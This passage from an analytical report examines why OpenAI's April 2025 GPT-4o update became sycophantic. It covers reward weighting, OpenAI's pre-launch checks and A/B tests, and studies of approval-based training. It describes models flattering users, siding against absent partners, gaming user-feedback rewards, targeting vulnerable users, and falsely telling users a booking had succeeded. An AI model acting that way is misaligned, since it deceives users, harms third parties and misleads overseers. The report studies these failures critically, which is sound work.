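Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 changes each total by only 0.04, yet the validating reply goes from rare to usual. A smaller β would make this shift more gradual without moving the crossing point from w = 0.375.

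The example also shows how two changes that look harmless when tested separately can do damage together. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the balanced reply ahead by 0.68 to 0.62. Fresher data might instead include conversations where the primary signal separates the two replies less, scoring the balanced one 0.75 and the validating one 0.55. With w still at 0.2, the balanced reply again leads by 0.68 to 0.62. With both changes, the validating reply leads by 0.655 to 0.645.

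The primary signal could also have lost influence in other ways. OpenAI didn't say what the fresher data was or how it might have contributed. Memory could have worked differently, by adding the woman's earlier complaints about her partner to the conversation before the model answered. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert notes that features like memory are very hard to test because OpenAI would have to invent user profiles covering the whole range of normal use.

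He also suspects that the thumbs score was too easy to raise. He argues that a model trained on several rewards improves fastest on the simplest one. If so, even a modest weight on the thumbs score could have had a large effect, since agreeing with someone is easier to learn than judging their situation well.

### A test with real weights

Meta has tried something close to the invented example on real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

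Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a weight of 0.1 than to the version trained without hearts, but its average helpfulness score was about 4% lower. With a weight of 0.3, users gave 28% more hearts and the helpfulness score was about 16% lower. Meta had not lowered the weight on helpfulness, but that score had less influence once the model was also trained on hearts, which is roughly what OpenAI says happened to its primary signal. The comparison isn't exact, because Meta applied each score to its own set of prompts instead of adding the scores up for every answer.

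The model trained with a weight of 0.3 also learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in reply after reply, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at 0.1, but the share of answers containing "bye" had already risen from 0.72% to 2.0% at that weight. It reached 2.8% at 0.3, so most of the increase had come before anyone noticed odd behaviour. The sharp crossing point in the invented example applies to one question and one pair of replies. Other questions would have different crossing points, so a model's overall behaviour can change gradually as the weight rises past more of them.

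Training may push a model toward the user's side more easily on personal advice than on factual questions. Shapira and colleagues show that when an answer either has some trait or lacks it, the shift caused by training grows with p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that had the trait before training. This product is largest when the model is evenly split and almost zero when it nearly always answers the same way. A model that reliably gives the correct historical date will rarely produce the user's wrong one, so training has few such answers to reward. It has no comparable information about the woman's partner and could plausibly give either reply. The experiments used factual questions, so the claim about relationship advice is inferred from the formula.

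### The person who never rates the answer

The woman can rate the reply as soon as she has read it, while she is still angry, and "people remember what matters to them" may well feel better that evening than a question about his side. If she gives it a thumbs-up, leaves him, and learns a week later that he had worked nights all week, the thumbs-up stays in the data. She could return to the old conversation and mark the reply down, but few people are likely to do that.

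Her partner can't rate the reply and may never know about it. If he has his own ChatGPT account, he can rate only the answers he receives, which may take his side just as firmly.

A reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user even when two partners' ratings favour opposite sides of the same quarrel, because both approved answers agree with whoever is typing. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model can learn to favour agreement even from data that covers both sides of a contested issue.

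The ratings are also less likely to catch mistakes that are unfair to the woman's partner. She can object if the model is too harsh on her, but if it is too harsh on him, she may not know, and she may even be pleased. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix this, because they would come from people in her position, not his.

Having someone other than the user rate the answers would help with part of the problem. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, especially when that person is a user (quoted in Lambert). Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that separate raters should produce a less sycophantic model, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that share it. A paid rater reading the woman's message has no reason to be angry with her partner, but still has only her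 description of him.

The argument depends on users rewarding answers that take their side, which they don't always do. Someone who hopes to save a marriage may mark down a reply that tells them to leave it. The person with relationship OCD who blamed ChatGPT for their breakup regretted following its advice, but only afterwards. If the woman gave the validating reply 0.5 instead of 0.9, the balanced reply would score higher until w reached 0.75. The complaints in April 2025 are also evidence that many people dislike being flattered.

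Sean Goedecke, a blogger, doubts that users dislike flattery as much as the complaints suggest. He argues that the developers complaining on Twitter objected to flattery so heavy that it no longer seemed sincere, and that the average user may love being validated. If he is right, thumbs-down ratings would discourage clumsy side-taking but not subtler remarks like "It makes sense that you're questioning this," which are much less likely to annoy anyone than being called a genius.

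OpenAI hasn't published thumbs ratings by topic, so outsiders can't check which replies users prefer when they complain about a partner. Meta's figures are suggestive, because relationship support was among the three uses in which the models trained on hearts gained the most hearts. But Han and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to a more cheerful tone, and they didn't measure whether the answers took sides.

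Both of those models also ended their answers with a question about half as often as the version trained without hearts. Many of the missing questions were probably filler, such as offers of further help, but asking the user is usually the only way for a chatbot to learn more about an absent person. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff found the withdrawn update too eager to keep conversations going, which suggests that it had changed in the opposite direction. Hearts and thumbs may therefore reward different habits.

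### Could the primary signal speak for the partner?

OpenAI could also build the partner's interests into the primary signal by telling graders to mark an answer down for inventing facts about him, such as that he didn't apologize, or for judging his motives without evidence. If this cut the validating reply's primary score from 0.5 to 0.2, the balanced reply would score higher until w passed about 0.55. Graders could apply this rule without contacting him. Since they wouldn't learn why he forgot, it could make the model more cautious about him but not better informed. The rule would need an exception for cases such as violence, where caution could leave the user in danger.

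Scores that don't depend on the user's approval already exist. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance. In a 2026 passage that Willison quotes, the company said it found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion, and spoke frankly. Anthropic describes using it for measurement, but a developer could use a similar score as a reward signal. None of the four criteria covers fairness to other people, so the developer would have to add one that does.

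OpenAI hasn't said what its primary signal measured, or whether any of it concerned people outside the conversation. A signal that isn't based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may still favor agreeing with the user. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored these with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

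The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making the model more agreeable than it was before. In the invented example with w at 0.4, the penalty would be 0.02, the difference between the two totals. To apply it, the developer has to know that the belief is false. That is feasible for trivia, but nobody at OpenAI knows whether the woman's partner cares about her. They also warn that soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality, and much relationship advice falls between the two.

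### Competing explanations

OpenAI and its staff didn't always explain the failure the same way. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, first attributed it to the system prompt, writing after the Sunday-night fix that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt told the model to match the user's vibe and adapt to their "tone and preference" as the conversation went on. A model that adapts to the preferences of someone in the middle of a quarrel could easily end up on that person's side. The new prompt began, "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user."

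But OpenAI ruled out the line about the user's vibe as the cause, and it probably would not have then replaced the whole model if a new prompt had been enough. McLaughlin may still have been partly right, because the same instruction could have done little harm with the March version and more with a version that training had already made too agreeable.

In its 29 April post, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This would address the woman's regret if OpenAI found a way to record it a month later, but it wouldn't help her partner, whose satisfaction doesn't count in the short or long term. OpenAI also didn't explain in the post how short-term feedback had come to matter too much.

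The postmortem three days later supplied some of the missing detail, describing several changes that together weakened the primary signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding. After the rollback began, teams at OpenAI examined what had gone into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts can be true if user feedback was the largest of several causes, but they would lead to different repairs. OpenAI could lower the weight of user feedback and keep everything else if that was the main cause, but it would have to test changes together as well as separately if the combination was the cause.

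Other remarks from the company fit either version. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using their feedback (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025). In a podcast episode released in July (OpenAI, 2025), either Mark Chen, the company's research chief, or Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had trained the model to give answers that would get more thumbs-up ratings, and that this could make it more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly".

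Mikhail Parakhin, the former Microsoft executive who had commented on the update that April, claimed that ChatGPT was designed to flatter users because they reacted badly to honest descriptions of their personalities, according to The Decoder. He was speaking as an outsider, and OpenAI's posts contain no such claim. Lambert writes that a surprising number of respected people in AI also thought the change was intentional, but he calls it a simple error in training and evaluation. OpenAI says it did not intend the outcome, which supports Lambert's view, but it did deliberately choose to reward answers for users' approval.

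OpenAI's posts are also inconsistent about whether that choice was new. On 29 April, the company described thumbs data as one of the things it uses to teach its models, as if this were normal practice. On 2 May, it said the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. OpenAI may have previously used them in another way, such as to choose example answers, or it may have already had one reward based on thumbs and added another. The March version had drawn similar complaints, and thumbs data might help explain that version's flattery too if OpenAI was already training on it. If OpenAI only started in April, the earlier flattery must have had another cause.

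OpenAI could separate the explanations by training the same model several times, leaving out one change each time, and comparing the answers. It has published no such experiment, but it said it had tested the changes individually before combining them, so it may already have had some of the models needed. It called its finding an "early assessment". Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that the company had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had explained its decision to release the update much better than the origin of the sycophancy.

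## Why did the checks before launch let the update through?

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a new version of GPT-4o before general release: offline evaluations, safety evaluations, A/B tests and spot checks. The April update did well on the first three, and OpenAI released it even though the spot checks left some staff with doubts.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidate versions that spring, each trained slightly differently. They picked the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety and tested them on users, and the version called HH did best. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH before the full release, but by then the user test results already favoured it.

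### Offline and safety evaluations

In an offline evaluation, OpenAI runs a fixed set of prompts through a candidate model and scores the answers. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model. OpenAI said the results "generally looked good", even on the sets that tested behaviour. It hasn't published the prompts or the scores, so outsiders can't tell what it counted as a good personality.

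None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid it in the *Model Spec*. Some of the company's researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff were also building sycophancy tests, and that some AI experts were astounded OpenAI didn't already have one. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public collections of such tests.

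The public tests might not have caught bad advice about a partner. Much of the research that Georgetown Law describes concerns false statements in mathematics, common misconceptions, or users' opinions on politics and philosophy. A model could reject false arithmetic and still take a wife's side against her husband. OpenAI could have tested for this without knowing which partner was right. It could have written the story of the forgotten anniversary twice, once as the woman would tell it and once as her partner would, and checked whether the model blamed the other person both times.

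Such a test would also have to detect more than effusive praise. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a developer who tells a model to avoid sycophancy might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". A model could pass a test for flattery and still calmly tell the woman that her doubts make sense.

OpenAI could block a release over a poor result in its safety evaluations, but these mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user. The woman with the anniversary asks in good faith, and any harm to her partner comes from an answer that seems kind to her. OpenAI also tested answers in some high-stakes situations and gave suicide and health as examples, but it didn't mention relationships.

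If the screenshot of the reply praising a user for stopping medication was genuine, even the health tests evidently didn't rule out such replies. OpenAI hasn't said how the update scored on them. The tests may have missed this behavior because their prompts were mostly direct questions. A model might correctly advise someone who asks whether to stop taking their pills, and still congratulate someone who says they have stopped.

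OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress, and it didn't usually hold back a launch over them. It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and risky new products. The company expected this update to be subtle, so it presumably didn't red team it.

Rushed testing may have been part of the reason. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from 10 April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. More time might have helped the staff who tested the model by hand. But running the same safety evaluations for longer would not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because none of them measured sycophancy.

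### Why the A/B test was a weak check

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test might have caught one kind of problem, where the model had learned to write answers that scored well in training but annoyed real users. In the test, people reacted to new answers in their own conversations, whereas in training OpenAI probably relied on a reward model's predictions of what people would like.

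The A/B test was much less able to show that users were liking the wrong thing, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. The test also counted users' choices between side-by-side answers, and the update may have been trained on choices like these too. A February 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima, describes OpenAI showing users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and training updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. The Journal's sources didn't say whether the April update was one of those updates.

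In the invented anniversary example, the validating reply scored well on user feedback in training because people in the woman's position liked having someone on their side. Another woman with the same complaint, trying the finished model in an A/B test, would probably like the reply for the same reason. The test would then repeat the bias in the training feedback while appearing to confirm that the reply was good.

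The A/B test may even have added to the problem, because OpenAI was using it to choose among several versions. Suppose five versions differ slightly, by chance, in how readily they agree with people. If users like agreement, the most agreeable version has an advantage in the test, even if OpenAI never used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in training. The company hasn't said how many versions it tested or how far ahead HH was.

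OpenAI also looked at totals, which can hide serious harm to a few people. In a hypothetical test of 100,000 users, 1,000 ask about a quarrel with a partner. The new version gives terrible advice to 200 of them, who are so upset that they never come back. Among the other 99,800, one more person in every hundred returns the next day because the new version is more pleasant. The new version gains 998 users and loses 200, so it comes out well ahead in the total.

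The A/B test would be worse at detecting bad advice than that example suggests, because some people who get bad advice would use ChatGPT more, not stop using it as the example assumes. If the woman leaves her partner that night, she may return in the morning to ask about flats, and again to ask how to answer his messages. The test would count her return as a sign of satisfaction. If the model had instead persuaded her to ask him what happened, and they had made up, she might have had no reason to open the app.

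Neither ratings nor return visits measure what happens to a user's relationships. OpenAI has acknowledged a narrower problem, that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Breaking down the ratings by topic might have supplied some of that detail, but a user's partner would still not have been giving ratings.

Users liked HH in the A/B test but complained loudly about it after launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it, and people who post about chatbots on X may not be typical. Flattery may also please people at first but annoy them with repetition. OpenAI suggested something similar in its first explanation, saying it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". It didn't say how long the test had run.

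### The testers' doubts and the decision to launch

For the spot checks, experienced model designers who know the *Model Spec* well spend a lot of time talking to each candidate and judge, partly by taste, whether it seems helpful and respectful. Only these checks picked up the problem before launch, but they didn't produce a number to compare with the A/B results.

OpenAI says some of these testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". It also says that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that "sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

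Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had said HH felt off. They report that HH was too eager to validate the user "with over-the-top language" and to keep the conversation going. According to three employees, the team created an internal Slack channel to discuss "this problem of sycophancy".

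These accounts conflict, though perhaps less than they seem to. When testers complained about over-the-top language, they may have been describing sycophancy, while OpenAI classed the complaint as one about tone and style. They may also have raised sycophancy on Slack but not in any formal record of the testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the Slack channel before the launch but don't give its date. The team could have set it up to discuss GPT-4o in general, which would fit OpenAI's remark about earlier discussions.

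If the channel was about HH and existed before 24 April, OpenAI's statement is misleading at best. The company had an interest in saying that nobody had named the problem, since ignoring a clear warning looks worse than ignoring a vague one. The employees were speaking months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong, and people easily remember their doubts as sharper than they were. The dated Slack messages would probably settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

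OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results solely because of "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries agree, writing that "performance metrics won out over vibes". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account identifies who made the final decision. Georgetown Law listed that among its open questions in July 2025.

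The decision is partly defensible, because a few people's sense that a model is slightly off is weak evidence, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. The testers might have just preferred the old style. If thousands of users prefer the new one, it isn't obvious that a small team's taste should outweigh theirs.

The good results had little bearing on what the testers had noticed. No evaluation measured sycophancy, so good scores couldn't rule it out, and a win in the A/B test was if anything a reason for more suspicion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flattering version has an 80% chance of winning such a test and a version without that fault has a 50% chance. If the testers' remarks had left OpenAI thinking there was a 25% chance that HH was too flattering, the win should have raised that to about 35%. The win could still mean that HH was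 more useful in other ways.

### What OpenAI already knew about emotional use

OpenAI had some warning in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the behaviour "on our radar". But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

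On 21 March 2025, about five weeks before the update, OpenAI published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, a summary of two studies it had carried out with the MIT Media Lab. This was the company's first published research on how ChatGPT affects users' emotional lives.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They had a language model check more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name, so that no person had to read them. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most people rarely had conversations with these signs, but a small number of the heaviest voice mode users had them more than half the time.

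The other was a four-week trial, which 981 people completed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who spent more time on it each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the trial, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels on these measures.

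That doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonelier. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but people chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and someone with fewer friends may have more time for a chatbot. Phang and colleagues found that people who were less sociable at the start had a slight tendency to use ChatGPT for longer, with a correlation of −0.09. The correlation between time spent and the change in sociability was stronger, at −0.22, but time spent still accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

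The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Phang told the newsletter Platformer that these were "correlations from a preliminary study" and that he didn't want to draw strong conclusions (*How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*).

Nobody could have predicted HH's behaviour from these results. The survey and much of the conversation data dated from late 2024, the research was largely about voice, and the trial didn't compare a flattering model with a frank one. The closest comparison was reassuring, because people who got the more engaging voice did no worse overall than the others.

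Yet the researchers had already described two weaknesses that the A/B test turned out to have. Phang and colleagues warned of "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot uses social cues such as sycophancy and mirroring to raise its preference ratings. In the March summary, OpenAI noted that effects on a small group of users "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends". A few weeks later, it approved the update based on preference ratings and overall averages.

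The trial also measured participants' contact with family and friends, which the A/B test did not. Fang and colleagues used a questionnaire, so OpenAI had at least one way to find out whether people were withdrawing from others. This method takes weeks and depends on people filling in forms. It also wouldn't show whether someone had a good reason to see less of a brother or a husband. The researchers didn't ask the relatives, and they left the effect of chatbots on users' "relationships with others" for future work.

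### Did OpenAI optimise for engagement?

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days during its board turmoil in November 2023, thought the company's intentions made no difference. He wrote during the April complaints that flattery was "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls", and that the same thing was happening with Microsoft's Copilot (VentureBeat).

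He is probably right that chatbots are steadily pushed toward agreeing with users. If a company keeps choosing the version that users like most, and users like agreement even slightly, agreement will tend to build up over many updates. But "inevitable" is too strong, because how far the model drifts also depends on what else the company measures and whether anyone can stop a release that wins its A/B test. The Model Behavior team noticed the fault in time, and OpenAI could have listened to the team.

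Others accuse OpenAI of intending this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* claims that the company optimised the chatbot "specifically to boost interaction rates", and that management approved HH over the Model Behavior team's warnings to put engagement first. It attributes this to the New York Times, but the Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries doesn't go that far. They write that OpenAI "turned a dial" that made usage go up, which could mean either that OpenAI wanted more usage or only that usage rose as a result. They also don't report that the team told anyone not to release HH. Lawyers for people suing OpenAI make a similar charge, that with GPT-4o, engagement and long conversations came before safety.

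There is good evidence that OpenAI cared how often users came back. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. This was controversial, and he recalled colleagues asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025 (To Vima).

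OpenAI says it counts return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The phrase appears in its reply to the Times and in its August 2025 blog post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. In the post, the company says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

This defence is reasonable for much of what people do with ChatGPT, since someone who gets working code on Monday will probably come back on Tuesday with another task. It is less convincing for quarrels. People may come back because the advice helped, or because it made things worse and they now have more to ask about. Some may come back mainly for agreement they don't get from anyone else. The point about time spent also applies to visits, since a good answer about a quarrel may mean the user doesn't need to ask again.

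Some people at OpenAI had seen the danger years earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, was troubled in 2020 by how emotionally vulnerable people were using the company's technology. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots "to engage with people and keep them coming back" carried risks, and that some of the harm was foreseen.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, reports in One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* that OpenAI denied, in public and in private conversations, intentionally trying to manipulate people's feelings. OpenAI's conduct mostly fits that denial, since it published a rule against flattery and withdrew the update within days. A company that wanted a flattering chatbot would probably have done neither.

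The evidence supports a narrower charge than The Decoder's. Return visits helped HH win the A/B test, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than its own testers' judgment. In that sense, OpenAI selected for engagement. But nobody has shown that OpenAI used return visits as a reward signal in training, or that anyone there set out to make the model flatter people.

OpenAI could have tested its interpretation of return visits by counting how many users who asked about a partner came back about something else, and how many came back angrier about the same argument. It has not published any such figures.

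## Does rewarding users' approval produce one-sided advice in experiments?

OpenAI's explanation of the April update depends on three claims: that people prefer validation when they rate an answer, that training on their ratings makes a model more validating, and that this happened to GPT-4o. Outsiders can't retrain GPT-4o, but they can test the first two claims by asking volunteers to rate different answers and by training other models on approval. Researchers had run versions of both experiments before April 2025.

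### Evidence from before the update

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a team mostly from Anthropic looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 existing comparisons. In each one, a paid worker had seen two answers to the same request and chosen the more helpful. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature counted, using the formula

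probability that the worker chooses answer A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is a feature's estimated weight, and σ converts the total into a probability.

The formula correctly predicted 71% of the choices that the researchers had held back to test it. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was small. The workers also favoured truthful answers. Even a small preference for agreement can matter if training favours high scores strongly enough, as in the example with the invented anniversary figures.

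The team then tested what happens when a developer optimises for such preferences, by selecting answers with higher and higher scores from the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When the reward model's input included a user's request for truthful answers, the selected answers were more truthful. Without that request, the selection process had rejected some truthful answers.

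Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested training on thumbs ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played the users and rated answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training. After each round, the researchers retrained the model with KTO, a method that can learn directly from single ratings such as thumbs.

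In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them. The chatbot gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them and sometimes explaining how to do it.

This happened even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful support and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to identify the 2% from details in their backgrounds. It answered everyone else normally, so a developer checking average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong.

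Another of their settings is close to advice about an absent person. A user asks the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Users rewarded the false report because they couldn't check it. The woman with the forgotten anniversary also can't check a confident account of her partner's motives from inside the chat.

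The usual safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues added standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material, but it had little effect on the therapy chatbot. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. That helped in some settings, but the booking chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Two public sycophancy tests often showed no change in the harmful models, so adding a standard sycophancy test to OpenAI's release checks might not have been enough to catch the problem.

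However, the experiment shows only what training can do with ratings that favor harmful answers, not how many real people give such ratings, because the researchers built that preference into their simulated users. The basic runs rewarded the model only for user feedback, whereas OpenAI combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other signals. Meta's trial with hearts was more realistic on both points, but it didn't measure whether the answers were one-sided.

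### How people rate advice about their own conflicts

The simulations did not involve real people. The best evidence about real people comes from a study of interpersonal conflicts published in *Science*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by comparing 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with human judgments.

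One comparison used 3,027 requests for advice that advice columnists or Reddit users had already answered. The humans endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The models did so "48% more", apparently meaning 48 percentage points, which would put them at about 87%. This counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, about 885 of the 3,027 for the typical model. The researchers tried several ways of counting the rest, and the models still endorsed people's actions much more often than humans did.

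Cheng and colleagues also compared models' judgments with those of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

That figure is less bad than it sounds, because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and a coin toss would also have cleared about half of the posters. The figure shows that the models judged these posts poorly, but it can't show by itself that they lean towards the user, because the sample included no posters whom the forum had cleared. The advice requests are better evidence of a lean.

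The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one over excluding someone or over boundaries in a relationship. They discussed it over eight exchanges with one of two modified versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random.

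In the live conversations, people rated the approving version's answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 9%. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Across all three experiments, its quality ratings were 9% to 15% higher.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving version were about 25% more convinced they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

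In one experiment, half the participants read replies in the voice of a close friend and half read neutral ones. The friendlier voice made no significant difference to how they rated quality or whether they would come back, but approval from the chatbot did. Cheerfulness, which seemed to account for most of the extra hearts in Meta's trial, may matter more in other kinds of conversation.

The approving replies also mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. Many participants still described the approving model as "objective" or "fair". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that participants described both versions this way about equally often. If people can't tell a one-sided answer from a fair one, they can't use their ratings to discourage one-sidedness, even if they dislike it.

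The experiments' main weakness is that they compared approval with condemnation. According to the preprint, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody rated a balanced reply like the one in the anniversary example.

Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. This is mildly encouraging, because users might then rate a balanced reply nearly as highly as a validating one. If so, the 0.5 gap between the two user-feedback scores in the invented anniversary example would be too wide. Participants rated approving replies only about half a point out of seven higher than outright condemnation, so their lead over a tactful, balanced answer may be small.

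The other limits are more ordinary. People who say they would use a chatbot again may not do so. The researchers chose fairly minor, ambiguous conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone, and they asked for ratings right after a single conversation. This last limit matters less here than usual, because a thumbs-up is also an immediate reaction.

### Where the preference weakens

Two papers from autumn 2026 make people's preference for agreement look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined human ratings and separated justified agreement from unjustified agreement, which earlier work had often failed to do. The researchers, at Meta, used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 answers, the model's grades matched the majority of human labels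 92% of the time.

They applied it to three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
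| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site, comparing two models | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF is the dataset used in the 2023 analysis of 15,000 comparisons. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple explanation that human ratings teach models to flatter, and the column for all claims supports this conclusion. They also cite earlier work by Cheng's group on four datasets, which found only slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers.

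The columns on moral and interpersonal claims are less reassuring. The largest figure in the table comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and is for claims the grader judged wrong. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to a ChatGPT user rating advice about a quarrel. The annotators for Community Alignment, a project meant to capture diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to claims judged wrong.

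As more depended on the user's claim, the gap also changed in opposite directions. It roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the paid workers of HH-RLHF. This fits John Schulman's suspicion of ratings that users give to answers to their own prompts, although the overall gap was slightly larger for the paid workers than for Chatbot Arena's users.

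The 23.4 figure warrants some caution. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, which differ in more than agreeableness, so people might have chosen the more agreeable answer because it was better written. The researchers also examined many combinations of claim and dataset, and some would stand out by chance.

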